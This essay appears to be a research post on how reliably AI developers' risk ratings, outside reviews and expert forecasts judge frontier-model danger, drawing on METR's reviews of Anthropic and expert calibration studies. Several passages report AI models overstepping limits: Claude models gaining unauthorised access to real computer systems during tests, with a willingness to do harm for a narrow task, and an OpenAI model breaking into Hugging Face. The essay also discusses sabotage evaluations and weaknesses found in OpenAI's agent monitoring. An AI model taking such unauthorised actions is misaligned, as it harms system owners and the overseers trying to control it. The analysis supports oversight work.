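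METR's review had a mild version of the problem with the staff survey, where Anthropic followed up only with the people who had given alarming answers. METR had more reason to ask about claims that looked doubtful than about claims that looked convincing, and some of Anthropic's private replies persuaded it to drop or downgrade an objection. In a less reassuring reply, Anthropic disclosed that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 had probably done worse on it than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that result and slightly more worried that other experiments contained errors nobody had caught, which seems the right reaction.

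A reviewer who starts from the developer's text may be anchored on its rating. METR's March verdict repeats Anthropic's wording, "very low but not negligible". METR may have been anchored, or it may simply have agreed with the claim it was asked to assess, and there is no direct test of which.

Anchoring on the structure of the argument would be harder to notice. Anthropic's 2025 report listed nine routes by which sabotage could lead to catastrophe. The report on Opus 4.6 listed eight, leaving out the one in which a model leaks information to damage its developer. METR accepted that low risk on all eight routes meant low risk overall, and it didn't mention the ninth. Anthropic may have had a good reason to drop it. METR did notice that the newer report also left out an assumption, that no other major developer uses Claude on a large scale. But it knew about that assumption from Anthropic's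 2025 report, so in both cases it was working from the company's own list.

METR has also written an assessment itself. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies took part, but METR decided how to set out the argument. That should reduce the influence of any one company's framing, although reviewers who write their own framework can become attached to it instead.

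### The dispute over METR's independence

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that METR is not, because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. Much of the evidence for this closeness comes from METR, which discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks this understates the problem, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Mother Jones also notes a tie to OpenAI, whose board member Paul Christiano is married to Cotra.

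Personal ties don't seem to have softened the published reviews. METR's criticism got sharper over the year, and the review with the most access produced the most uncomfortable finding. The reviewers don't seem to have been looking for that finding, since Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. None of this shows what a reviewer without any ties would have concluded, and social closeness could have subtler effects, such as making some explanations seem plausible enough to leave unchecked.

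The terms of access are a more serious worry than the friendships. Anthropic chose to let METR in and could redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the companion to the November review, opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers speed up, which may well be true. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. But as Rodriguez reports, METR admits that readers have to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. The public therefore still has to trust a small group's opinion about evidence it can't see, which was the original problem with release reviews.

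Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes a problem that even a perfectly independent reviewer would face. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with established rules, but AI developers don't make standardised claims about risk that a reviewer could verify or falsify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A reviewer therefore has to decide what would count as good evidence and then judge whether the company has it. Replacing METR with strangers might remove a bias, but the strangers would have to make the same judgements with less experience.

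### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so at once. Mother Jones reports that six METR staff are to have such access. *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a column in The Blaze hostile to the arrangement, reports that the first agreement was for eight weeks and covered an investigation of four security incidents.

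The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a smaller trial that OpenAI had already run. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and their devices had to stay in the building. The researchers found several weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its AI agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that the company could redact. This time the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

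Two people found all this in three weeks, which is a strong argument for access, since even a careful reading of a risk report would not have revealed the same flaws. It also suggests there were more to find. A security practitioner quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." In his experience, auditors of large systems find real problems in the areas they have time to examine, and readers then mistake this for assurance about everything else. Another practitioner in the same article calls the arrangement the best news of the week. Both could be right, as long as nobody assumes the evaluators approved areas they never examined.

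Amodei's proposal cites bank supervision as a precedent, but bank supervisors don't need a bank's permission to be there, while METR currently needs permission from AI companies. Companies have reason to be cautious because evaluators could take secrets to a rival or have them stolen. METR (2026) has disclosed two attacks on its systems that it considered near-misses, though it believes the attackers got no sensitive information. Stricter confidentiality would address the companies' concern but leave the public with even less evidence.

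### What surfaced later

Anthropic's own ratings of misalignment risk rose during 2026, from "very low but not negligible" for Opus 4.6 in February to "low" by August. In between, it called the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models" and reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It thought the errors weren't dangerous at that level of capability but reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

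Despite this rise, each rating, including February's, could have been correct when Anthropic made it, because the later ones cover stronger models. The higher rating for known chemical and biological weapons, however, was a retrospective correction that followed from the gap in Anthropic's filters, as a security specialist points out in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a reading of that report.

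Those filters are meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate and comment on the models' answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges there without the filters. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), a Russian news report, adds that the February risk report didn't cover these platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic later searched the conversations and flagged 1,197 as suspicious. It traced 757 of them to its own teams, read 62 closely and found no clear malicious use.

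The February judgement assumed that the filters covered the traffic, which was false for these platforms. It seems nothing terrible happened, so the judgement would count as a success if scored only on outcomes. Even perfect calibration about what a model can do would not have protected against the false assumption, and neither would the outside reviews, because METR was looking at sabotage and automated research. Anthropic sensibly concluded that other problems it doesn't know about are now more likely.

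On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious.

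The last search is much more convincing than the first, mostly because it covered far more places. But a search that misses half of all such incidents would find all four known ones about 6% of the time, so finding all four is only moderate evidence that the search misses few incidents. That evidence is even weaker if anyone tuned the search with those four in mind.

The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic had a record of it in its files, but apparently neither Anthropic nor METR knew about it when Anthropic published its report on the model in February and METR reviewed the model in March. In a note introducing its review, METR wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't been in public use for weeks "without major incidents". That statement about public use remains accurate as far as anyone knows, but it could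 only take into account incidents that somebody had found.

Companies can also change their explanation of an incident. Anthropic told Congress that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", since a test environment had connected the models to the internet by mistake. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company later backed away from this explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and also to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. By then the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online in one of the institute's own tests. The testers had given the model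 internet access on purpose, so a mistaken connection couldn't explain those actions.

OpenAI was also surprised in July, when one of its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company later changed its reviews, which suggests it no longer thought its earlier precautions were enough. Cotra notes that after that summer's incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety.

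The withdrawal of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release is harder to interpret as a test of judgement, because a withdrawal alone doesn't show whether the reviewers misjudged the danger. A company might withdraw a model because it proved more dangerous than its reviewers estimated. It might also do so because somebody with power over the decision was willing to accept less risk than the reviewers were, in which case their estimate could have been accurate.

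### What one bad outcome can show

Suppose one reviewer puts the chance of a catastrophe from a release at 1%, another puts it at 5%, and the catastrophe happens. It was five times as likely under the second estimate, so someone who had thought the two estimates equally plausible should now be 83% confident in the 5% figure. The catastrophe doesn't refute either reviewer, because both said it was possible. One catastrophe is slightly stronger evidence than 30 releases without one, which favour the 1% figure by about 3.5 to 1. If exactly one of 30 releases ended in catastrophe, the evidence favours 5% over 1% by only about 1.5 to 1.

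A bad outcome is much stronger evidence against an extremely low risk estimate than against a moderate one. If a reviewer is 99% sure that the risk is one in 100,000 and allows a 1% chance that it is one in 100, a single catastrophe should make that reviewer about 91% sure of the higher figure. A reviewer who had put the risk at 5% would have much less to revise.

None of the events of 2026 was the kind of catastrophe that the ratings describe, so this arithmetic doesn't apply to them directly. A break-in during a test doesn't show that a "very low" probability of mass death was wrong. But the incidents do test the smaller claims on which the ratings depended. For example, the claim "The filters cover all our traffic" was false in February, and anyone could have attached a probability to it. A reviewer who said 95% would have got a Brier score of 0.90, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1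 is the worst possible.

A very bad score on one claim doesn't prove that the writers were overconfident. If an argument rests on 40 claims and perfectly calibrated writers are 95% sure of each, about two should turn out false. If the claims are independent, the chance that all 40 are true is only 13%. To measure calibration, somebody would have to list the claims in advance and count the ones that held up as well as the ones that failed, because news stories tend to report the failures.

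Hindsight makes this worse, because people who know how something turned out tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was. In February, the contractor platforms were one of many things that might have needed checking, though it now seems obvious that somebody should have checked them. The same bias can also make a decision look better than it was, as months of public use without incident could do for the approval of Opus 4.6.

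The best protection against hindsight is a dated record of what people expected. METR asked for something close to this in October 2025, when it recommended that Anthropic make more predictions about its models' performance, partly to calibrate expectations. It also wrote that arguments from "not finding any concerning incidents" would be more convincing if Anthropic put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents. METR wrote this almost three months before the January incident and nine months before Anthropic disclosed any of the four, so this criticism, at least, was not made in hindsight.

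## Tests of experts on questions with known answers

AI developers have few dated predictions to check, but experts in other fields have made thousands. Many come from studies that used the Classical Model, a method that scores experts on calibration questions and can weight their estimates by their scores. Since 2006, analysts have used it on subjects including volcanoes, airport safety and child health insurance. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed 49 of these studies, in which 530 experts answered 580 calibration questions from their own fields. Roger Cooke invented the method and has co-written most of the analyses that defend it, but the data are public and some of his critics have used them.

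### How often the truth falls outside the range

About three-quarters of the 530 experts failed the calibration test at the usual 5% level, and most of those who failed weren't close to passing. A perfectly calibrated expert would fail this fairly lenient test about one time in twenty. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, counted 87 experts who passed and 233 who failed in an earlier set of 33 panels, and about a third of all the experts scored below 0.0001.

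The pass rate doesn't show how often the experts' ranges missed the true value. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) lists every result from one panel, in which 20 experts gave 90% ranges for 16 questions as part of a 2018 study of ice sheets. Of the 320 ranges, 128 (40%) clearly missed the true value, though 90% ranges should miss only 10% of the time. In another 19 cases, the true value is so close to the edge of the range that rounding hides whether it falls inside. Counting all 19 as misses would raise the rate to 46%. The best expert missed once or twice, and the worst missed at least 12 times.

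That result comes from only one panel, but it is fairly ordinary. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, report that people's 90% ranges typically contain the truth about half the time. To test whether expertise helps, they asked IT professionals and students in San Diego about both the IT industry and the students' university. Experts and novices were about equally overconfident. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth, which should have made them contain it more often, but they were also narrower, and the two effects cancelled out.

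If AI reviewers are similar to the experts in these tests, a company has good reason to ask the people who know a model best, because their best guesses will be closer to the truth. It has much less reason to trust their estimates of how far off those guesses could be.

### Are some experts reliably better?

The gap between the best and worst expert on a panel is usually very large, but with ten or so questions each, some of it must be luck. Cooke and his co-authors tested how much. For each question, they randomly assigned the panel's answers to imaginary experts, and they repeated this 1,000 times per panel. In 20 of the 49 panels, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of its shuffled versions. If the experts differed only by chance, that should have happened in two or three panels.

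So the differences between experts are mostly real, although Cooke and colleagues estimate that in about a fifth of panels they may not be. The test can't show how long the differences last, because each expert answered all the questions in one study. Someone who was tired or careless throughout would look just like someone with poor judgement.

Other researchers attribute more of the overconfidence to the questions. Lin and Bier (2008), in *A study of expert overconfidence*, examined about 5,000 ranges from older panels and found that overconfidence differed significantly between studies, experts and questions. Lin and Wang (2008), in *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations*, concluded that overconfidence varied less between experts than between questions, so using calibration questions to pick better experts might achieve little.

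Part of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) looked at 40 larger panels with 698 experts. The question explained 40% of the variation in where the truth fell within an expert's stated distribution, while the expert explained only 8%, because colleagues tended to guess too high or too low together. Whether the 90% range contained the truth depended more on the expert. Calibration questions may therefore be good at finding people whose ranges are too narrow, but poor at finding the one person who would avoid a mistake that everybody else makes.

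Shared mistakes also make agreement an unreliable sign of accuracy. Cooke found that the level of agreement in a panel didn't predict its performance. The experts who agreed most with their colleagues about which values were plausible tended to score well when the panel as a whole was well calibrated and badly when it wasn't. A release panel therefore can't cite its unanimity as evidence that it is right.

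### The dispute over performance weights

If some experts are better calibrated, giving them more weight should improve the panel's answer. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared performance-based weights with equal weights in 33 panels. They multiplied the calibration score of each combination of the experts' answers by its information score, which rewards narrow ranges. Performance-based weights scored higher in 32 panels.

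Analysts had chosen the weights to do well on those same questions, which can make the results misleading. In a panel on the effectiveness of surgical procedures, performance weights scored 0.61 against 0.36 for equal weights on the questions used to set the performance weights. When the analysts set the weights on some of the questions and tested them on the rest, performance weights did worse than equal weights on average, however the analysts divided the questions.

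Robert Clemen, who first raised the problem, proposed leaving out one question at a time, recalculating the weights without it and predicting its answer. Performance weights did better in nine of the 14 panels he tried, which could easily be luck. Shi-Woei Lin and a co-author later found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 panels, but no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40.

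Cooke replied that leaving out one question is unfair to performance weights, and he illustrated this with a coin. One expert says that heads has an 80% chance and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both have done equally well and get equal weight, so the combined forecast is 50%. Now remove one of the tails. The expert who favours heads has a better record on the remaining tosses and gets four times the weight of the other:

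(4/5) × 0.8 + (1/5) × 0.2 = 0.68

The combined forecast now gives tails only a 32% chance, and the analyst scores it on the tail that was removed. Removing a head lowers the forecast for heads in the same way, so the method makes the weights look bad every time. Over ten tosses, the forecasts look about 87 times less likely to be right than a steady 50%. On a new toss, the shift away from 50% would help as often as it hurt.

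That is a fair objection to Clemen's method, but it doesn't answer his question. Later researchers divided the calibration questions into a larger set for choosing weights and a smaller one for testing them. Colson and Cooke settled on using 80% of the questions to set the weights, and they averaged the results over every possible split. With ten questions, there are 45 such splits.

| Comparison | Panels | Performance weights did better in |
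|---|---|---|
| Same questions set and test the weights (Colson and Cooke) | 33 | 32 |
| One question left out at a time (Clemen) | 14 | 9 |
| 80% set the weights, 20% test them (Colson and Cooke) | 33 | 26 |
| The same 80/20 split, more panels (Cooke and colleagues) | 49 | 42 |

If performance weights and equal weights were equally good, 42 or more wins out of 49 would be extremely unlikely. But performance weights won by giving narrower ranges. On the test questions, their average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights, where a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. Performance weights were therefore slightly less well calibrated but much more informative. That trade-off might suit a government choosing a flood defence, but it might not suit a release panel worried about overconfidence.

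The benefit of performance weights also depends on how well calibrated the panel's best expert is. Where that expert's calibration score was above 0.5, performance weights did about 2.1 times as well as equal weights on the combined measure, compared with 1.2 times where it was lower. The weights can also be unstable. In the 2018 ice-sheet study, eight of the 20 experts received some weight in at least one of the 560 possible splits, and for seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to the full weight depending on the split.

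*Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) uses the older panels to test an alternative to both equal weights and the Classical Model for combining experts' judgements, with a different scoring rule. This method did better than both on most questions, although its advantage over the Classical Model was smaller. The test left out one question at a time, so Cooke's objection applies here too.

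### What plain averaging achieves

For a release panel, the most useful result in these data may be that equal weights perform well. Only about a quarter of individual experts pass the calibration test, but the equally weighted combination passed in 32 of Colson and Cooke's 33 panels. Equal weights aren't fitted to the answers, so the criticism about reusing questions doesn't apply. The combination does better because, when overconfident experts give narrow ranges in different places, averaging their distributions produces a wide one that is more likely to contain the truth.

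This works only if the analyst averages the distributions rather than the ends of the ranges. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, which is just as narrow as the original ranges and which both experts think is almost certainly wrong. Averaging the distributions keeps both possibilities. When analysts averaged the ends in the same 33 panels, the result failed the calibration test in 18. IDEA, the structured method that combines discussion with two private estimates, also averages the lowest and highest estimates separately. Its discussion round may bring the ranges closer together first, but the problem remains when two reviewers firmly disagree.

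Asking experts for ranges also improves the group's best guess. In one panel, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their median estimates was 533, but the median of their combined distribution was quite close to 200 because a few very high guesses had less influence on it. Across the 49 panels, averaging the experts' medians typically gave an error 1.46 times as large as taking the median of the equally weighted distribution, and 1.65 times as large as using performance weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for ranges and combining them into one distribution, which doesn't require calibration questions.

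A company could do this for quantities, such as how many attacks will get past a safeguard. For the probability of a single event, each expert gives only one number, so there is no distribution to average and the choice of pooling rule still matters.

### Anchoring

In the best-known experiment on anchoring, described in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then what the percentage was. Although the number had no bearing on the correct answer, the median answer was 25% for people who had seen 10 and 45% for people who had seen 65.

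Irrelevant numbers can sway professionals too. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, in *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), had German legal professionals read about a shoplifter and roll loaded dice before choosing a sentence. The average sentence was about five months for those who rolled a 3 and nearly eight for those who rolled a 9. Wording can have a similar effect. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (2022), a review of research on expert judgement, notes that experts estimate an action's effectiveness differently when a question mentions deaths instead of survival.

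Anchoring has also replicated better than many famous findings in psychology. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein and colleagues repeated four anchoring questions with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. All four showed the effect, and in each case the gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups was larger than one standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individual answers vary. But the participants were mostly students and online volunteers answering trivia, with little information except the anchor. Someone who has spent two weeks testing a model should have more evidence to weigh against an anchor.

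A release review's anchors, such as the last model's risk rating, are also evidence, unlike a random number from a wheel. A company could measure how much these anchors shift reviewers' ratings by giving two groups the same test results with different draft ratings. It would need about 17 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation, and about 64 in each group for half a standard deviation, which is more than most release reviews could find.

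### How the question changes the confidence

The way an organiser asks for estimates can also change how sure the experts sound. In *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence*, Nemet, Diaz Anadon and Verdolini (2016) put on a common scale the results of 16 studies in which 169 experts estimated the 2030 costs of five energy technologies, including solar and nuclear power. Experts who answered in person gave wider ranges than those who answered online or by post, though their best-case estimates were more optimistic. Experts from private companies were generally more confident than academics and public officials.

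These findings are about how confident the experts were, and nobody could yet check that confidence against 2030 prices. A wider range is better only if the narrower ones were too narrow, which the calibration data make likely. The researchers also compared different studies with different experts, so the in-person effect could partly reflect who agreed to be interviewed. Still, interviewing each reviewer in person instead of sending a form is an easy precaution for a company to take.

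Evidence on the wording of questions is more mixed. IDEA's four-step format lets experts choose their own confidence level after giving a range. In a test of this format, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *How To Survey Confidence*, 80% ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time, which is still overconfident but much less so than in earlier studies. The case for IDEA's order of questions is weaker. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* tested whether giving the range first improves the best estimate and found no significant effect in eight of nine tests. The order made no difference to the calibration of the ranges either, so it does no harm, but organisers shouldn't expect it to improve judgements.

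People also tend to give ranges of about the same width whatever confidence level the organiser asks for, according to the 2022 review. A typical range may therefore be far too narrow for 90% confidence but less so for 50%. This supports Anthony O'Hagan's preference for quartiles and suggests that a reviewer's claim to be "99% sure" deserves particular suspicion.

### Voting in turn and voting together

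Drug approval is perhaps the closest parallel to a release review. The US Food and Drug Administration asks committees of outside specialists whether, for example, a new drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The members discuss incomplete evidence and vote, and the agency then makes its own decision. Members used to vote one after another, so later members knew how earlier ones had voted. The agency now has everyone vote at the same time.

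A simple model shows why voting order could matter. Suppose a committee has 11 members, and each has a 70% chance of privately reaching the right view, independently of the others. If they vote in turn, each member follows their own view unless the other side already leads by two or more votes.

| | Majority is wrong | Vote is unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody votes at once | 8% | 2% |
| Members vote in turn | 16% | 58% |

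Voting in turn doubles the chance of a wrong decision, because two early mistakes can lead the rest of the committee to vote the same way. It also makes the result look far more convincing, because most decisions are unanimous. This happens in the model even though no member is timid or dishonest. Each member reasonably assumes that two colleagues who agree probably know something, but doesn't realise that the next eight votes add no information.

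Copying is harder to detect in real committees. A run of identical votes could mean that members copied each other or that the drug was good. Comparing votes from before and after the change wouldn't settle which, since the committees were judging different drugs. Simultaneous voting also can't undo any influence from the discussion beforehand, when everybody may have learned what the most respected member thinks. For a release panel, private estimates before the discussion would protect against more of this influence than a simultaneous vote at the end.

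### Differences between these experts and release reviewers

Experts in many fields give ranges that are too narrow, and AI reviewers probably do too, though how badly is a separate question. According to the 2022 review, experts judge well when they work on fairly regular problems and get constant feedback. Bettors at racecourses, for example, set odds that matched the horses' actual chances almost perfectly. Release reviewers are in nearly the opposite position. They get little feedback on their judgements about serious harm, and they have only a few generations of powerful models to learn from, each somewhat different from the last.

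Experts who review a model before release also often work for its developer. The energy comparison is weak evidence that people in private companies express more confidence, but those experts weren't deciding whether their own employer could launch a product. None of the calibration studies described here measured how making such a decision affects judgement, so pressure from a launch date would add to the overconfidence they found.

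If each reviewer has a 26% chance of being well calibrated, as the experts in these studies did, a panel of five has a 22% chance of including no well-calibrated reviewer. The true chance may be higher, because experts who work on the same questions seem to fail together. About a fifth of the 33 panels in Colson and Cooke's data had no expert who passed the test, and many of those panels were much larger than five. If passes had been distributed randomly among the experts, only about a tenth of the panels would have had none. Release reviewers may be even more likely to fail together.

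Related questions can also distort the scores. The Classical Model's calibration score treats each question as a separate piece of evidence, and *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for questions that are related. Ten questions about one new model would be closely related. If the model were much stronger than expected, a reviewer could get all ten wrong for that one reason, and a lucky guess about its overall strength could look like ten good judgements. A developer would learn more from ten questions spread over several models, but it would have to start collecting the answers well before it needed them.

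## Forecasts about AI that could be checked

Release reviewers have to predict what people will be able to do with a model. Unlike calibration studies about volcanoes or airport safety, a few studies can show how good anyone is at this, because they asked for predictions about AI and the results are now known. In 2025, experts expected AI to help beginners in a biology laboratory much more than it did. But most forecasters have underestimated AI's performance on written tests and, lately, the speed of AI research.

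### Beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The trial gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to work on tasks that resemble the steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 people chosen at random could use the internet and the best language models of the time, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which materials to pick.

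The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so.

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 forecasters to predict the two success rates. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median answers in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The last column shows one median divided by the other.

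| Group | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 30 biosecurity experts | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups | |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Luck can't explain the error in the "with AI" column. If the true success rate had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, it would have been about 0.3%. The overall forecast for people without AI was less clearly wrong, since a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time.

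The forecasters clearly overestimated what beginners would achieve. They probably also overestimated how much AI helps, but the trial is much weaker evidence for that. With so few successes, the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it to 2.6 times, so a doubling is still possible. Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further before failing, with a larger share of its members completing 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

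The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, but this distinction makes them look better. They expected beginners to do well with or without AI, and the ratio they implied, 1.3, is close to the pooled estimate of 1.4. They may simply have forgotten how hard the work is for someone who has never done it.

The ranking of the groups is also uncertain, since there were only 17 virologists. None of Parry and colleagues' tests between groups reached the usual 5% level of significance. When they repeatedly resampled the forecasters, though, the three groups kept the same order more than 75% of the time. The makeup of the 15 most accurate forecasters, judged on 12 questions, is somewhat stronger evidence: ten were superforecasters and five were biosecurity experts. If the groups had been equally good, the chance of finding no virologists among the top 15 would have been about 1.5%.

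The trial's planners made a larger error than the typical forecaster. After consulting experts and running pilot tests, they assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, so they calculated that about 75 people per group would be enough. By the same standard, a trial designed around the superforecasters' 8% and 16% would have needed about 280 per group. Overconfidence about beginners' abilities is therefore partly why the trial couldn't settle how much AI helped them.

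### After the forecasters saw the result

The forecasters also estimated the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

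In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates also ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. Parry and colleagues found substantially narrower ranges in the second. But the forecasters saw the true results and their colleagues' opinions at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the narrowing came from learning and how much from going along with colleagues.

The forecasters lowered their estimate only from 0.3% to 0.2% after learning that their typical forecast for the AI group was five times too high. Such a small revision may have been about right, because the trial covered beginners, a few laboratory tasks and the models of mid-2025, while an outbreak could come from a skilled scientist or a laboratory leak. The forecasters cut their estimates of beginners' ability to build a virus by much more. However, anchoring on their first answers could also explain the small revision.

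The forecasters expected less change in the laboratory itself. Their median forecast was 7% success with AI if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 ran from 6% to 7.5%. That is a difference of about one person in a group of 77, and luck alone could easily move the result by more. The narrow range shows that the forecasters agreed closely, but it doesn't show how sure each of them was. They had just seen the 2025 models make little difference, and most evidently thought that a year of better models would make little difference too.

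### Written tests that models passed early

An earlier survey by the same institute was wrong in the other direction. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated how particular AI abilities would change the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

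*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent did not expect an AI model to match a top team of virologists on a virology troubleshooting test until after 2030. When researchers checked, OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The summary in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* dates such achievements to the months after the survey. The respondents were therefore wrong by more than five years about a future event, rather than unaware of a result that already existed.

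By the panel's own reasoning, the estimated risk should have risen fivefold once o3 passed the test. Yet the wet-lab forecasters, whom the institute surveyed after that, also started at 0.3%, even though they were estimating the risk of a slightly broader kind of disaster. They were a different group with a larger share of superforecasters, so perhaps no individual was inconsistent. The similar estimates are still a reason to be wary of if-then judgements, which capability thresholds depend on. People may say that a test result would alarm them and then not be alarmed when it arrives.

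Tournament forecasts from 2022 contain similar misses. The XPT, the tournament about long-run dangers to humanity, had 169 participants, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that people had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
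| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Someone who gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance would get a Brier score of 0.95 on that question, close to the worst possible. But anyone who underrated language models in 2022 would have missed all four questions for the same reason, so these aren't four independent mistakes.

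Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group did better than two simple rules: assume that nothing will change, or extend the current trend. The median forecast of the whole group was much more accurate than a typical individual's but still no better than extending the trend. The rules had an unfair advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, and assuming no change is always right about those. It would still be useful for a release panel to record the trend forecast before each round of tests and check whether its reviewers do better.

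The accurate forecasters in the XPT didn't agree about the long-run dangers either. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero. In the wet-lab study, the 15 most accurate forecasters gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, close to the full group's 0.3% given how widely opinions ranged. Such accuracy scores would therefore be of little help to a company deciding whose estimate of catastrophic risk to believe.

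Newer forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on a very hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The miss is less striking than it sounds because the test had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and a model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five about 5% of the time.

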